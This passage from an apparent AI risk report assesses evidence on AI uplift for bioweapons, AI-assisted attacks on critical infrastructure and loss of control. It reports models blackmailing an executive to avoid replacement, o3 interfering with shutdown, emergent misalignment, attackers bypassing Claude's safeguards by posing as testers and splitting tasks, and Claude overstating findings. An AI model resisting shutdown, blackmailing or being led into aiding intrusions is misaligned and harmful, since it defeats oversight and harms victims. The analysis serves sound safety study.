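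They concentrated on one core task, which began with choosing materials and a method, a step that could be done entirely on a computer. Of the 77 people in the AI group, 60 got as far as requesting materials. The notebooks showed that many participants had requested several materials, only some of them correct, and then used the wrong ones. By the last attempt, 27 people were using the wrong materials and another four the wrong method. Of the 29 who could have succeeded, 12 did (41%). The original analysis had counted 56 of the 60 as having made the right request, so with only 12 successes, the practical work looked like the main obstacle.

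If all 60 had received and followed correct advice, and 41% of them had then succeeded, there would have been about 25 successes instead of 12. This is an upper estimate, because people who spot the right answer among wrong ones are probably also better at the practical work. It also covers only one of the tasks that participants had to finish. But it shows that bad advice explains a good part of the result, and developers can fix bad advice. Rodriguez and colleagues found that models from 2026 no longer make several of these mistakes and handle badly written questions much better.

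So the trial's reassuring result applies to the models of mid-2025. There is some reason to think a repeat would find a larger benefit, but how much larger is a guess until somebody runs one. Active Site planned to publish a follow-up trial in late 2026, but by then newer models may have overtaken the ones tested. According to METR, developers released four new leading models during the eight weeks of the first trial.

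People with more training might get more out of AI because they can recognise a bad answer. Anthropic found that its Mythos and Opus models helped biologists with doctorates work much faster and write better plans for complex virology experiments. Yet every plan contained an error that would have made it fail, Hindustan Times reports. The models also tended to encourage unworkable ideas instead of proposing alternatives. Sonia Ben Ouagrham-Gormley, who has interviewed former participants in Cold War weapons programmes, points out that users who need a model's help will not know when its advice is bad. Her point is strongest for novices, because an expert who needs help with one step may still be able to check the rest.

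Developers have begun to test whether models can do a scientist's work. *Biosecurity Evals in the GPT-6.2 System Card* (Turner, 2026) describes three such tests by or for OpenAI. The model has to predict the outcomes of 21 unpublished experiments by seven academics, invent new methods for computational biology, and carry out simulated laboratory work on harmless organisms. A good score would matter more for assessing what skilled groups could do than what a lone novice could do, but a simulation does not reproduce the practical difficulties that stopped most of Active Site's participants.

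### What "cannot rule out" means

Bengio and colleagues report that in 2025 three developers strengthened the safeguards on new models without having shown that the models gave dangerous help. Anthropic released Claude Opus 4 under stricter protections, although its tests had not definitively shown that the model had reached the company's threshold for them. Anthropic calls this a precautionary decision, made because improved test scores had removed an earlier assurance. OpenAI classed GPT-5 Thinking and ChatGPT Agent as "high capability" in biology and called this precautionary, since it lacked definitive evidence. Google DeepMind added protections after Gemini 2.5 Deep Think set off an early-warning alert.

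These decisions do not prove that AI makes biological weapons easier to build. Suppose that uplift becomes dangerous above some level, and that a trial gives a range of plausible values for uplift. If the whole range is above that level, the trial is evidence of dangerous uplift. If the whole range is below it, the trial rules out dangerous uplift. If the level falls within the range, the developer can neither show dangerous uplift nor rule it out.

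In Active Site's trial, the range for the completion rate with AI ran from 0.24 to 2.62 times the rate without it. The trial can therefore rule out danger if it would take a fivefold increase to be dangerous, at least for those models and tasks, but not if a doubling would be enough. The range also includes the possibilities that AI gave no benefit or made things worse. A very small trial would have a very wide range and hardly ever rule anything out, so a failure to rule out danger may reflect the size of the study as much as the model.

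The phrase still carries some information. Until recently, developers could point out that their models did worse than experts on the written tests, which is what Shah and colleagues call an "inability" argument. Once the models beat the experts, developers could no longer make that argument. If every dangerous model would pass the written tests and half of the harmless ones would too, a failure shows that a model is harmless, while a pass only doubles the odds that it is dangerous. The laboratory trial suggests that more than half of harmless models would pass, which makes a pass even weaker evidence of danger. So when models began to pass in 2025, the main change was that developers lost evidence of safety.

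The developers could reasonably act without being sure of the danger, because a mistake could kill a great many people, while a filter costs some money and wrongly refuses a few questions. METR adds that safeguards take months to build, so a company that waits for a trial to show they are needed will not have them ready. But the developers based these decisions on test results, so counting the decisions as further evidence of danger would count the same tests twice.

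Anthropic made a similar statement about skilled users in September 2026. The Western Journal's *Anthropic Says It Stopped Foreign 'Bad Actors' from Using Claude AI* quotes the company as saying that its models from 2025, including Claude Opus 4, had been well below the point where they could give a sophisticated user meaningful help with dangerous research. Anthropic could no longer give that assurance for its current models. Its assessment of the 2025 models is consistent with the precautions of that year, which mainly concerned novices recreating known weapons, since an AI system might help a beginner reach a known result while having little to offer a specialist.

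### Requests from real users

Anthropic made that statement in *Detecting and countering misuse of AI* (2026), a report on misuse of its models that the company disrupted between December 2025 and August 2026. The report includes five biological cases, which Business Standard summarises in *Anthropic says it blocked AI use linked to biological weapons research*.

In one case, a user asked Claude to help write a grant application for research to make the mosquito-borne chikungunya virus spread more easily and evade the immune system. Anthropic's safety filter blocked the request. The application presented the researchers as civilians, but the work had ties to a military research institute. The request came through an intermediary platform that evaded Anthropic's regional restrictions and sent refused questions to other companies' models with looser safeguards. After Anthropic banned the accounts,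 the operator returned under new identities. A block by one company may therefore only delay a determined user.

In the second case, a researcher outside the United States exchanged thousands of messages with Claude over several weeks while planning work on how bird flu adapts to mammals. The filters kept the researcher from using Anthropic's more capable models, and the weaker ones helped mainly with study design and data analysis. Anthropic estimates that the uplift was limited. A third case concerned a state-associated laboratory's grant application for research on orthopoxviruses, the group of viruses that includes smallpox. The other two cases concerned toxins.

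These cases show that people connected with states use AI for research that could make pathogens more dangerous and make some effort to get access, but not that anyone was building a weapon. Scientists study the same questions to develop vaccines and recognise dangerous strains in nature, and Anthropic describes the bird flu work as having both peaceful and harmful uses. When it examined 30 days of activity from what it calls adversarial state institutions, it found roughly 35 research efforts, most of them ordinary civilian science. Outsiders have to take much of this on trust, because the company withheld the names of the institutions, the countries and the techniques.

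How the bird flu case bears on the idea that the gravest risks have the weakest evidence depends heavily on the researcher's purpose. If the researcher wanted a weapon, AI has already contributed to a real step towards a pandemic, but if the goal was a vaccine, AI was helping with medicine. An accident during well-meant research could also start an outbreak, though that is a different scenario from an attack.

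### Viruses that AI has designed

The concern extends beyond chatbots to biologists' specialised design tools, which train on biological data much as chatbots train on text. Hindustan Times' *Silicon meets DNA* reports that researchers at Stanford University and the Arc Institute used such tools to design complete working genomes, and that 16 of the designs became viruses that infected and killed the bacterium *E. coli*. Bengio and colleagues call this the first use of generative AI to design a whole genome.

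The experiment shows that a virus designed by AI can work, which had been an open question. These viruses infect bacteria, not people, and the experiment doesn't show whether the same approach would produce a human pathogen, let alone one that spread well enough to start a pandemic. It also provides little evidence about what novices could do, since a specialist team chose, built and tested the designs.

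Design tools could, however, change a part of the calculation that chatbots mostly leave alone. The earlier formula gave H the same value with and without AI. That is reasonable if AI only helps people to copy a pathogen that already exists. A tool that could design something worse than nature has produced would raise H itself, to H₁, and the harm that AI adds would become

H₁a₁s₁ − H₀a₀s₀.

In that case even a small group of skilled users would matter, and a trial with novices would miss most of the danger. Safeguards are much rarer on these tools than on the leading chatbots. Bengio and colleagues cite a survey of 375 biological AI tools in which only 3% had any safeguards. In another study, 23% of the best-performing tools had high potential for misuse, and more than half of those were fully open source.

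In 2025, the US National Academies of Sciences, Engineering, and Medicine considered tools of this sort and judged that any harm from those then available would probably be local. The technology has since advanced. Two signs of this are the viruses that infect bacteria and Anthropic's withdrawn assurance about skilled users. The judgement is therefore out of date and cannot settle what the tools of late 2026 can do, but nobody has shown that it has become wrong. Neither development involves a new pathogen that spreads between people, which would be needed to turn local harm into a pandemic.

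### Whether anyone would try

American universities award almost 10,000 doctorates a year in the biological and biomedical sciences, yet the deadliest biological attack in modern American history, the anthrax letters of 2001, killed five people. Transformer uses these figures to argue that people with the skill to carry out such an attack rarely have the motive. Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, fears that AI will give the skill to people who already have the motive, and that one of them will eventually use it.

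In the laboratory trial, about one novice in 15 finished the core tasks using only the internet, without AI. Luca Righetti, a senior author of the trial, warns against dismissing the fact that any of them succeeded. Their success is a reason for worry, but it also suggests that something other than a lack of laboratory skill keeps attacks rare. Perhaps it is the difficulty of getting materials and working in secret, or perhaps very few people want to carry out an attack. Those obstacles would remain even if AI removed the skill barrier completely, although AI might help with some of them too. The Aum Shinrikyo cult, which attacked the Tokyo subway with the nerve agent sarin in 1995, made the poison but released it badly and killed 14 people. Most tests of AI cover making a weapon rather than planning an attack.

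Forecasters seem to agree that skill is only part of the problem. In the Forecasting Research Institute's *How Well Did Superforecasters and Experts Predict Wet Lab Skill Uplift*, they predicted that a human-caused outbreak would be about twice as likely if a future trial found a fivefold uplift for novices. These predictions are opinions, so they count as level 1 evidence, but they suggest that an uplift figure should not be converted directly into a risk figure. That mistake is easy to make when uplift is the only part that anyone has measured.

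States have fewer practical obstacles. Andrew Weber, a former American defence official, told The New York Times (*Anthropic says it blocked possible efforts to build biological weapons*, 2026) that Russia, China and North Korea continue to develop prohibited biological weapons, and he wants access to the most capable models limited to trusted researchers. A government that develops a weapon may not intend to use it, particularly a contagious one that could reach its own population. But if Weber is right, skilled users are the ones to worry about, and the largest trial studied beginners. METR urges researchers to start piloting trials with teams of experts, though it expects these to be much harder to run.

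### Severity and evidence levels

| Scenario | Severity | Evidence |
|---|---|---|
| A local poisoning or outbreak, planned with AI help | 3 | 2 |
| An engineered pandemic that kills over a million people | 5 | 2 |

The anthrax letters killed five people and are a fair guide to the severity of a local attack, so a local attack is at level 3. The pandemic is at level 5 by definition. Both risks get level 2 for evidence because researchers have run controlled tests of steps towards such attacks, but no attack with AI help is known.

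The graver scenario scores no lower on evidence than the milder one, but this is partly because the evidence scale is coarse. An attacker who can make a known virus or toxin has done most of what a local attack requires. A pandemic also requires a pathogen that spreads from person to person faster than the response can contain it, and no published trial has tested whether AI helps with that. If the scale had half-levels, the pandemic would probably score lower.

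One could also argue for putting the pandemic at level 3, which requires a step towards the harm in real use. The bird flu researcher used AI for weeks on work that could help someone create a pandemic strain. A catastrophic risk would then have strong evidence, which would be a clear exception to the inverse relation. By the same reasoning, the cases involving toxins would raise the local attack to level 3.

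Level 2 seems right for now, because this research is a step towards an attack only if somebody intends one. Breaking into a power company's network is fairly clearly hostile, but a virologist planning a study of bird flu could be doing what a health ministry would want. The score depends on the purpose of a few researchers whom Anthropic has not named, and proof that one of them was working on a weapon would change it.

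## AI-enabled attacks on critical infrastructure

Strong evidence of a grave AI risk is more likely to be found in cyberattacks than in biology, because an intruder's purpose is usually easier to judge. Criminals and state-backed groups already use AI to break into computer networks, and a long regional blackout could do enormous damage. But nearly all of the known attacks involve stolen data, so they provide little direct evidence about the risk of blackouts.

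Critical infrastructure means the systems a society cannot do without for long, such as electricity, water, hospitals and payments. Governments define it more broadly. The American list includes chemical plants, food production and "commercial facilities" such as hotels and shopping centres, so an attack on officially designated critical infrastructure does not necessarily threaten anything essential.

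The harm an intruder can do also depends on which computers they reach. Office networks hold email, invoices and customer records. Utilities and factories have a second set of computers, called operational technology, that run the physical equipment. These include programmable logic controllers, small rugged computers that open valves and start pumps. An intruder in the office network can steal data and demand a ransom, but normally has to get into the operational technology to cut off the water. This section covers attacks by people who direct AI. An AI agent that breaks into a system against its instructions is a case of misalignment.

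### Espionage and extortion

In September 2025, Anthropic noticed that a Chinese state-sponsored group was using Claude Code, Anthropic's coding tool, to break into organisations. The company's *Disrupting the first reported AI-orchestrated cyber espionage campaign* (2025) reports that the group went after roughly 30 targets, including technology companies, financial institutions, chemical manufacturers and government agencies. The operators told Claude that they worked for legitimate security firms and were testing defences. They also divided each attack into small tasks that looked harmless on their own.

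Claude mapped the networks, looked for weaknesses, tested stolen passwords and sorted the data by intelligence value. People chose the targets and approved the important steps, such as moving from reconnaissance to a break-in. In one typical sequence, Claude ran for one to four hours and a person worked for two to ten minutes. Anthropic estimates that Claude did 80 to 90% of the tactical work.

That figure measures how much of the work people did, not whether the attacks succeeded. If people now do only 10 to 20% of the work, the same staff can run five to ten times as many operations. In the notation used earlier, needing less labor should mainly raise a, the probability that someone attempts an attack. It is little evidence about s, the probability that an attempt succeeds. Anthropic confirmed only a handful of successful break-ins, and nobody knows how many a skilled team would have managed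 without AI. Claude also often exaggerated its findings, reported passwords that didn't work and presented public information as a discovery, so its operators had to check its output.

Anthropic inferred the 80 to 90% figure from the speed and volume of requests, and outsiders can't check it. The account is embarrassing for the company, but it also promotes the model's abilities. Still, it is hard to see why Anthropic would invent the campaign, and the finding that AI did most of the routine work doesn't depend on the exact percentage.

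Criminals also use Claude Code to make money. In August 2025 Anthropic described a large extortion operation that relied on it. According to Particle News' *Anthropic details AI-driven extortion spree as it tightens safeguards on Claude*, the operation affected 17 organisations, including some in healthcare and the emergency services. The ransom demands ran from about $75,000 to more than $500,000, and Claude helped to set them by analysing the victims' stolen financial data. The healthcare and emergency services victims count as critical infrastructure, but the criminal's leverage was the threat to publish stolen data. Publishing such data can harm patients without interrupting their treatment.

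There are now many examples of people misusing AI for cyber operations. Anthropic studied 832 accounts that it had banned for cyber misuse between March 2025 and March 2026. It concluded that the most dangerous users now stand out by how well they organise AI to carry out a series of tasks, rather than by technical skill. The September 2026 misuse report that contained the biological cases also covers cyber operations. CyberScoop lists a Russian-aligned espionage campaign against more than 20 organisations, and a group of Chinese undergraduates who used Claude to produce tools for breaking into systems.

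All of these cases became public because a company caught somebody. Attackers who hide their purpose better, or who run a model on their own computers, don't appear in the record. The record is therefore good evidence that AI-assisted theft happens, but a poor guide to how often or to how skilled the best attackers are.

### Tests on simulated networks

The UK AI Security Institute tests how well AI models can attack cyber ranges, which are simulated networks built by experts. One range, "The Last Ones", represents a corporate network and takes 32 steps to complete. Another, "Cooling Tower", represents an industrial control system. Anthropic's Mythos Preview completed the corporate range in 6 of 10 attempts and was the first model to complete the industrial range, succeeding in 3 of 10. OpenAI's GPT-5.5 completed the corporate range in 3 of 10 attempts.

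Ten attempts give only a rough estimate of a model's success rate. A model that succeeds three times in ten could have a true rate anywhere from about 7% to 65%, so the difference between the two models on the corporate range may be due to chance. The more important result is that a model can now sometimes complete an industrial attack that no earlier model had completed. The institute got this result from a later version of Mythos Preview than the one in its previous reports, which means a developer can change the risk without announcing a new model.

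The ranges are easier to attack than many real networks. According to the UK AI Security Institute, they have no defenders or security tools, and a model isn't penalized for setting off an alarm. The institute therefore can't say whether Mythos Preview could attack a well-defended system. But utilities often aren't well defended. Many are short of staff and money, according to *AI is getting better at hacking power and water systems* (Sabin, 2026), and they hesitate to test or upgrade equipment because doing so might interrupt service.

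Anyone can download an open-weight model, and no company can then ban them from using it, as Anthropic can ban an account. The abilities of these models therefore matter a good deal. The US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST) ran Kimi K3, a Chinese open-weight model, on "The Last Ones". Kimi K3 reached step 17 of 32 on average, compared with step 28.5 for the most capable American models, and finished once in ten attempts. GLM-5.2, the best open-weight model in June 2026, had reached step 11. NIST concludes that Kimi K3 can attack small, weakly defended company networks without human help, a description that would fit the networks of quite a few water utilities.

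In 2025 the UK AI Security Institute found that open-weight models were six to ten months behind the leading ones on cyber tasks. Its later tests found a smaller gap, but it warns that this doesn't predict how soon open-weight models will match the recent gains of Mythos Preview and GPT-5.5. If the gap stays under a year, a safeguard on a leading model delays an attacker by months.

The security company Frenos tested how well ten AI models could plan attacks on industrial systems. Sabin reports that three of them produced successful attack plans in roughly 90% of attempts. Three others that Frenos also considered frontier models succeeded in only 18 to 32%. The best foreign open-weight model succeeded in 36% and the best American one in 5%. Frenos did not name the models, so nobody else can check whether the low scores reflect a lack of ability or a refusal to help.

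A plan that counted as successful in this test would not necessarily have worked as an attack. Frenos gave the models information about the targets, and Yeni Şafak's *Study finds AI models plot infrastructure attacks in 90% of attempts* reports that some plans left out critical steps or assumed access that the attacker didn't have. The test also did not show that a model could find a target or carry out an attack without human direction. But Frenos used fairly simple software to guide the models, and thinks better software might have raised the scores. The company sells protection against such attacks, which is a reason to have the test repeated independently before relying on the 90% figure.

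### Power, water and health systems

The most detailed public case of AI leading an intruder towards physical controls comes from Mexico. Between December 2025 and February 2026, an unknown attacker broke into several government organisations and stole large amounts of data. One victim was the water and drainage utility for the Monterrey area. The industrial security company Dragos examined more than 350 files from the operation, most of them malicious scripts written by AI. Dragos' *AI in the Breach* concludes that Claude carried out most of the technical work. Infosecurity Magazine's *OpenAI and Anthropic LLMs Used in Critical Infrastructure Cyber-Attack, Warns Dragos* reports that OpenAI confirmed the attacker had used its GPT-4.1 model to analyse and summarise stolen material.

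The attacker had asked Claude to explore the utility's office network. Claude found a server that connected it to industrial equipment, recognised that the server might lead to the water system's controls, and marked it as an important target. As far as Dragos could tell, the attacker had not been looking for industrial systems and knew little about them. Claude then tried and failed to guess the server's password, and Dragos found no sign that the attacker ever reached the controls.

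Most research on AI and cyberattacks is about whether AI makes an attempt more likely to succeed. In Monterrey, AI apparently led to the attempt itself, by turning a data theft into an attack on a water system. This is only one case, and an experienced intruder might have noticed the same server without AI, though Dragos thinks that would have taken considerably longer. Dragos also cautions that AI gave the attacker no new ability against industrial equipment. In its investigations up to then, it had not seen attackers use AI that could autonomously break into infrastructure and disrupt it.

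Attackers disrupted American water systems in the summer of 2026, but the official accounts don't mention AI. FBI and EPA's *Malicious Cyber Actors Targeting Water and Wastewater Sector Internet-Facing Programmable Logic Controllers* (2026) says utilities in at least seven states had reported incidents since 27 July. Some utilities lost water pressure and some had flooding. CISA (2026), the US government's infrastructure security agency, added that the attacks had led to boil-water notices. The agency later counted more than 100 water systems attacked in July, according to SC Media's *Over 100 US water utilities had cyberattacks in July, says CISA*.

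*AI is making critical infrastructure easier to attack* (Sabin, 2026) connects these attacks with AI more closely than the official documents do. It describes an AI-generated script for attacking a device that had "played a key role" in the water attacks. But the script targeted Siemens controllers, whereas the FBI and EPA had seen the July attacks only on Rockwell Automation controllers. The same people may be behind both, but nobody has publicly shown that they used AI to cause the July disruptions.

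In *Defending Against an Active Threat to Siemens S7 Series PLCs* (2026), NSA, CISA, FBI, DOE and EPA report that attackers are using AI-written scripts, disguised as ordinary monitoring tools, on Siemens controllers in the United States. The agencies judge that the attackers are probably studying their targets and preparing to disrupt them. The targeted sectors include water treatment and the generation and distribution of energy (NSA, 2026).

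The agencies have not published the evidence behind their judgement about the hackers' intentions, and an intruder who reads data from a controller might want only information. Center for Infrastructure Security in the Era of AI's *U.S. Agencies Warn of Hackers Actively Attacking Siemens S7 PLCs* describes the activity as mainly reconnaissance, development and testing, with no confirmed destructive attacks. But there are few innocent reasons to disguise a script and run it on someone else's industrial equipment.

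Suspected Iranian hackers also shut down a British power plant for four days, according to *Suspected Iran-linked attack knocked UK power plant offline for days* (Zorz, 2026). The shutdown didn't affect the country's wider power supply. Nobody has publicly explained how the attackers did it, so there is no basis for saying that AI helped.

The 2025 extortion operation stole data from healthcare organisations. Together, these cases show AI-assisted theft, a failed attempt to reach a water utility's controls, and AI-written tools in use on industrial controllers. None of them shows AI helping to interrupt power, water or medical care.

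### How large the losses could be

Extreme losses from cyberattacks are much larger, relative to ordinary ones, than most people would expect. An attack can't destroy more than exists, so the possible damage isn't literally "unbounded", as people sometimes call it, but no one has established a ceiling.

Statisticians often describe such losses with a Pareto distribution. Above some minimum loss x₀, the probability that a loss exceeds x is

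P(loss > x) = (x₀/x)ᵃ.

Here a is an exponent that determines how quickly large losses become rare, and is unrelated to the probability of an attempt. If the probability of a loss greater than x is q, then x = x₀q^(−1/a). Making q 100 times smaller therefore makes x 100^(1/a) times larger, which is about 46 times for an exponent of 1.2 and about 316 times for an exponent of 0.8. By contrast, the height that one man in 10,000 exceeds is only about 10 centimetres greater than the height that one in 100 exceeds.

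The average loss is ax₀/(a − 1) if a is greater than 1, and infinite if a is 1 or less. When the average is infinite, the average of past losses never settles on a stable value, because eventually the loss from a single new disaster exceeds a large share of all earlier losses combined. An insurer who set premiums by the losses of the last ten years would probably charge too little.

A ceiling on losses makes the average finite, but the average then depends on where the ceiling is. Suppose the exponent is 0.8 and the smallest loss is $1 million. If no attack can cost more than $1 trillion, the average loss is about $75 million. If the ceiling is $100 trillion, the average is about $195 million. Knowing the average therefore requires knowing the largest possible loss, and past attacks provide almost no information about that.

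The exponent can also change a scenario's severity level. With the same minimum of $1 million and an exponent of 1.2, only one attack in 10,000 causes a loss above about $2.2 billion, which is severe (level 4). If the exponent is 0.8, that figure rises to $100 billion, where catastrophic losses (level 5) begin.

Data on industrial attacks are still too limited to distinguish these two exponents. TechTarget's *OT attacks shift from recon to physical control, raising stakes* cites the security company Waterfall's count of 57 cyberattacks with physical effects worldwide in 2025. The standard error of an estimated exponent is roughly a/√n, where a is the exponent and n is the number of losses. Even if we knew the exact cost of all 57 attacks, the 95% range for a true exponent of 1 would be about 0.74 to 1.26.

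Larger datasets exist for stolen data. Maillart and Sornette, in *Heavy-tailed distribution of cyber-risks* (2010), estimated an exponent of about 0.7 for the number of personal records lost in a breach. That would imply an infinite average number of records lost, but not necessarily an infinite average cost, because a breach of a million records doesn't cost a million times as much as a breach of one. The estimate also predates AI-assisted attacks and doesn't cover power cuts, which have different causes.

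The usual benchmark for an expensive attack is NotPetya, malicious software that Russia's military released against Ukraine in 2017. It spread to companies around the world, and the White House put the damage at more than $10 billion. That is severe on the scale used here, but about a tenth of the damage that would count as catastrophic.

Insurers have modelled more damaging attacks. *Business Blackout* (2015), by Lloyd's and the University of Cambridge, describes a hypothetical attack that damages 50 generators in the north-eastern United States and leaves 93 million people without electricity, some of them for weeks. It estimates the cost to the American economy at $243 billion, or more than $1 trillion in the most extreme version. In 2023 Lloyd's estimated that a major attack on a payments system could cost the world economy $3.5 trillion over five years. Both studies estimate the cost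 if an attack succeeds. They are useful for estimating H, the harm from a successful attack, but they are level 1 evidence that anyone could carry one out, and neither concerns AI.

Extreme losses are plausible largely because many organisations depend on the same equipment and suppliers. If 100 water utilities each have a 1% chance of failing on a given day, and the failures are independent, the chance that ten or more fail on the same day is less than one in ten million. If all 100 instead use the same controller with the same flaw, and there is a 1% chance each day that someone exploits it everywhere, the expected number of failures is still one per day, but the chance that all 100 fail together is 1%.

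The real attacks of July 2026 looked more like the second case. The attackers hit over 100 systems, many of them in the same few days, and the FBI and EPA noted that contractors had set up several victims' networks in similar ways. In August, attackers leaked nearly 850,000 files from Micro-Comm, which supplies technology to water utilities. A security executive told SC Media that someone could use such files and an AI model without safeguards to create tools designed for one supplier's equipment. This is speculation so far, but it describes how AI could make the largest losses larger, by reducing the work needed to attack many similar sites at once.

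### Recovery, deterrence and the attacker's interests

Most cyber damage is reversible. In the small city of Braham, Minnesota, workers noticed a malfunctioning well, restored a backup and restarted the plant in about 90 minutes. CBS News' *U.S. investigating whether Iran was behind cyberattack on Minnesota water systems* reports that no resident lost water. The city's water tower holds about two days' supply. More than 30 water systems in the state had trouble that week, and some ran their equipment by hand. A few days later, ABC News' *At least 12 states face cyberattacks on their water systems, sources say* (2026) reported no widespread disruption to water supplies.

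Power cuts have followed a similar pattern. In December 2015 hackers cut off electricity to about 225,000 customers in Ukraine, and engineers restored it within hours, partly by operating switches by hand. A technical failure, not an attack, caused a much larger blackout in Spain and Portugal in April 2025, and nearly everyone had power again by the next morning. Under the severity rubric, a blackout across several countries counts as catastrophic, but the Iberian one did far less damage than that word suggests. The harm from a blackout depends at least as much on how long it lasts as on how many people lose power.

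Braham's water tower shows why it matters how long a failure lasts. A 90-minute pump failure did residents no harm, and a failure of a day and a half might have done none either, but after two days the taps would have run dry. Hospitals' generators and shops' food stocks are also temporary reserves, so the harm from a blackout probably rises slowly at first and then very quickly as they run out. An attacker who wants a catastrophe must therefore prevent recovery, which is harder than causing a failure.

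Attackers could plausibly cause a long outage in two ways. They could destroy equipment that takes a long time to replace, as in the *Business Blackout* scenario. According to an executive quoted by SC Media, CISA confirmed that the attackers of July 2026 had changed some controllers to disable safety shutdowns while operators' screens looked normal. Such tampering could damage machinery. Attackers could also hit so many sites that repair teams can't keep up. If teams can restore ten utilities a day, the last of 100 waits ten days, even though each repair takes only hours. AI could help with this second method by doing much of the work of attacking each site, but there is no evidence yet that it helps anyone destroy equipment.

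Attackers also have reasons to hold back. Paddy Harrington, an analyst quoted by TechTarget, argues that organised criminals want money and that hurting people is bad for business. States know that their victims can retaliate. But if Iran was behind the attacks on American water systems, as investigators suspected, the prospect of retaliation didn't prevent them, although it may have kept them small. Investigators also considered whether someone else was imitating Iran, and an attacker who can't be identified is hard to deter. An attacker's intentions may also fail to limit the damage, as when the NotPetya software, which was aimed at Ukraine, damaged companies in many other countries.

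AI may weaken these restraints by changing who can attack. The people who knew how to damage industrial equipment used to work mostly for states, which have a lot to lose. Katell Thielemann, another analyst quoted by TechTarget, worries that activists or anyone else determined enough can now learn how industrial processes work. An industrial security specialist told Sabin that before AI, an attacker might have had to buy a controller or spend weeks with its manuals. Amodei has a similar worry about biological weapons. Thielemann's worry is a reasonable inference from what the models can do, but officials suspect traditional actors in the 2026 water attacks.

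Anthropic argues that the abilities that make Claude useful to attackers also make it valuable for finding and stopping attacks. If AI helped defenders more than attackers, it would lower the chance of a successful attack. This is quite plausible for a large software company, which can fix its products within days, but less plausible for a water utility that can't afford a security team and can't switch off its pumps to install an update.

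### From theft to a regional blackout

| Scenario | Severity | Evidence |
|---|---|---|
| Theft or extortion against one organisation | 2 | 4 |
| Interrupted service at one hospital or utility | 3 | 3 |
| Weeks without power across a region | 5 | 3 |

Ordinary extortion is at severity level 2, based on the ransom demands of 2025, though a large company could lose much more. Interrupted service is at level 3 because patients could die if a hospital lost its computers for days. The regional blackout is at level 5, based on the insurers' estimates and the assumption that the power stays off for weeks.

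Evidence about theft does support the blackout scenario to some extent, because the two begin in the same way. Suppose that a blackout takes four steps. The attacker has to enter a company's office network, cross into the control systems, take over enough equipment to bring down a region's grid, and then stop engineers from restoring it. The probability of success is

s = p₁ × p₂ × p₃ × p₄,

where each factor is the probability of completing one step, given that the attacker has completed those before it. The espionage and extortion cases are evidence that AI helps with the first step. The Monterrey case and the Siemens warning bear on the second. The Frenos test and "Cooling Tower" say a little about the third, in simulation. Nobody has published a test of whether AI can help to keep the power off.

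If AI triples p₁ and changes nothing else, it also triples s. How worrying that is depends on the starting value of s. If the blackout would cost $1 trillion and the chance of success rises from one in 1,000 to three in 1,000, AI adds an expected $2 billion of damage per attempt. If the chance rises from one in a billion to three in a billion, AI adds $2,000. The record of thefts fits both cases equally well. Fitting a Pareto curve to the cost of thefts doesn't solve the problem, because applying it to blackouts requires assuming that they are just very large thefts.

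The evidence for the regional blackout is nevertheless at level 3. That level requires a step towards the harm in real use, and the five agencies describe attackers using AI-written tools on controllers in the energy sector, probably to prepare for disruption. Since its severity is at level 5, the blackout is a catastrophic risk with strong evidence. It is a clearer exception to the inverse relation between severity and evidence than the engineered pandemic, whose evidence is at level 2.

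Attacks on critical infrastructure are a weaker exception than the scores suggest. Cutting power to a region for weeks requires far more than probing a controller at a single utility, but the scale gives the utility and the region the same score. Within this group of risks, evidence still gets weaker as the damage grows, from thefts that have certainly happened to a blackout for which attackers have at most begun to prepare. The blackout's score also depends on five agencies' judgment of what the attackers intend. If they wanted only industrial secrets, the best remaining evidence would be a failed attempt to guess a password at a water utility.

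## Misaligned behaviour and loss of human control

In 2026, OpenAI and Anthropic disclosed that AI agents under test had broken into the systems of real companies without anyone intending it, unlike the deliberate attacks on infrastructure. Until then, the evidence for a loss of control had come mostly from theory and laboratory experiments, so this risk seemed to fit the inverse relation between gravity and evidence better than any other. The incidents make it a possible exception, although a break-in lasting a few days falls far short of humanity permanently losing control.

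### The evidence up to January 2025

Hadshar (2023), in *A Review of the Evidence for Existential Risk from AI*, called the evidence "concerning but inconclusive". The strongest evidence was for specification gaming, in which a system satisfies the literal wording of its objective without doing what its designers wanted. OpenAI trained an agent to play a boat-racing game by rewarding it for hitting targets along the course. The agent went round in circles, crashing and catching fire, because this earned more points than finishing the race. A similar flaw had worse results in a health screening system introduced in 2019, which used the predicted cost of patients' care to estimate how ill they were. It rated Black patients as healthier than they were because less money had been spent on treating them.

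The evidence for the more worrying steps was thinner. Hadshar found only a few debatable examples of goal misgeneralisation, in which a system learns a goal that matches the intended one in training but departs from it afterwards. There were theoretical arguments that capable systems would seek power whatever their final goals, but no public example of a misaligned system doing so. Hadshar interviewed six researchers who work on existential risk from AI, none of them sceptics, and several said that experiments played only a small part in their concern. One, who admitted to "pulling this out of the air a little bit", put the weight of theory at about 60% and that of examples at 40%.

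In January 2025, the first *International AI Safety Report* called the probability of loss of control particularly contested. Some experts thought loss of control was implausible, some thought it was likely, and others saw a modest probability that deserved attention because the outcome would be so severe, according to e-mc2.gr's *What International AI Safety report says on jobs, climate, cyberwar and more*.

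### Laboratory experiments in 2025

In *Emergent Misalignment* (2025), Betley and colleagues trained OpenAI's GPT-4o on 6,000 examples of an assistant writing code with security flaws and not mentioning them. On a set of eight questions unrelated to programming, the trained model gave misaligned answers about 20% of the time, including that AI should enslave humans, while the original GPT-4o gave none. The researchers also trained a version on flawed code that the user had requested for a computer security class, and its answers to unrelated questions stayed normal. The flawed code alone therefore did not cause the change, which seems to have depended on the assistant harming users who had not asked for such code.

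This is a better example of misgeneralisation than any available to Hadshar. It also suggests that a developer who accidentally rewards one kind of bad behaviour might get several others. But the researchers selected the eight questions, and the rate was lower on broader sets. The model also only wrote about enslaving humans and did not try to do it.

Anthropic's *Agentic Misalignment* (2025) tested how 16 models from several developers acted when given the job of handling email at a fictional company. In the best-known scenario, the model reads that an executive plans to replace it that afternoon and is having an affair. Claude Opus 4 and Google's Gemini 2.5 Flash blackmailed him in 96% of runs, GPT-4.1 and Grok 3 Beta in 80%, and DeepSeek-R1 in 79%. Anthropic knew of no such case in real use.

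Claude Opus 4 used blackmail in 55% of the runs in which it wrote that the situation was real, but in only 6.5% of those in which it wrote that it was being tested. That could mean the model behaves worse when it takes the situation to be real. But the researchers grouped the runs by what the model wrote rather than assigning them at random, so another difference between the runs might explain the gap.

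Palisade Research, a non-profit, gave models simple maths problems and told them partway through that the computer was about to shut down. OpenAI's o3 interfered with the shutdown in 79 of 100 runs. When it was also instructed to allow the shutdown, it interfered in 7 of 100. In later tests, some models interfered up to 97% of the time despite instructions not to.

All three experiments are level 2 evidence, because researchers controlled the conditions and no outsider could be harmed. They suggest that misaligned behaviour is easy to produce in today's models, but provide much less evidence about how often it would occur if nobody were trying to produce it.

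### The breach of Hugging Face

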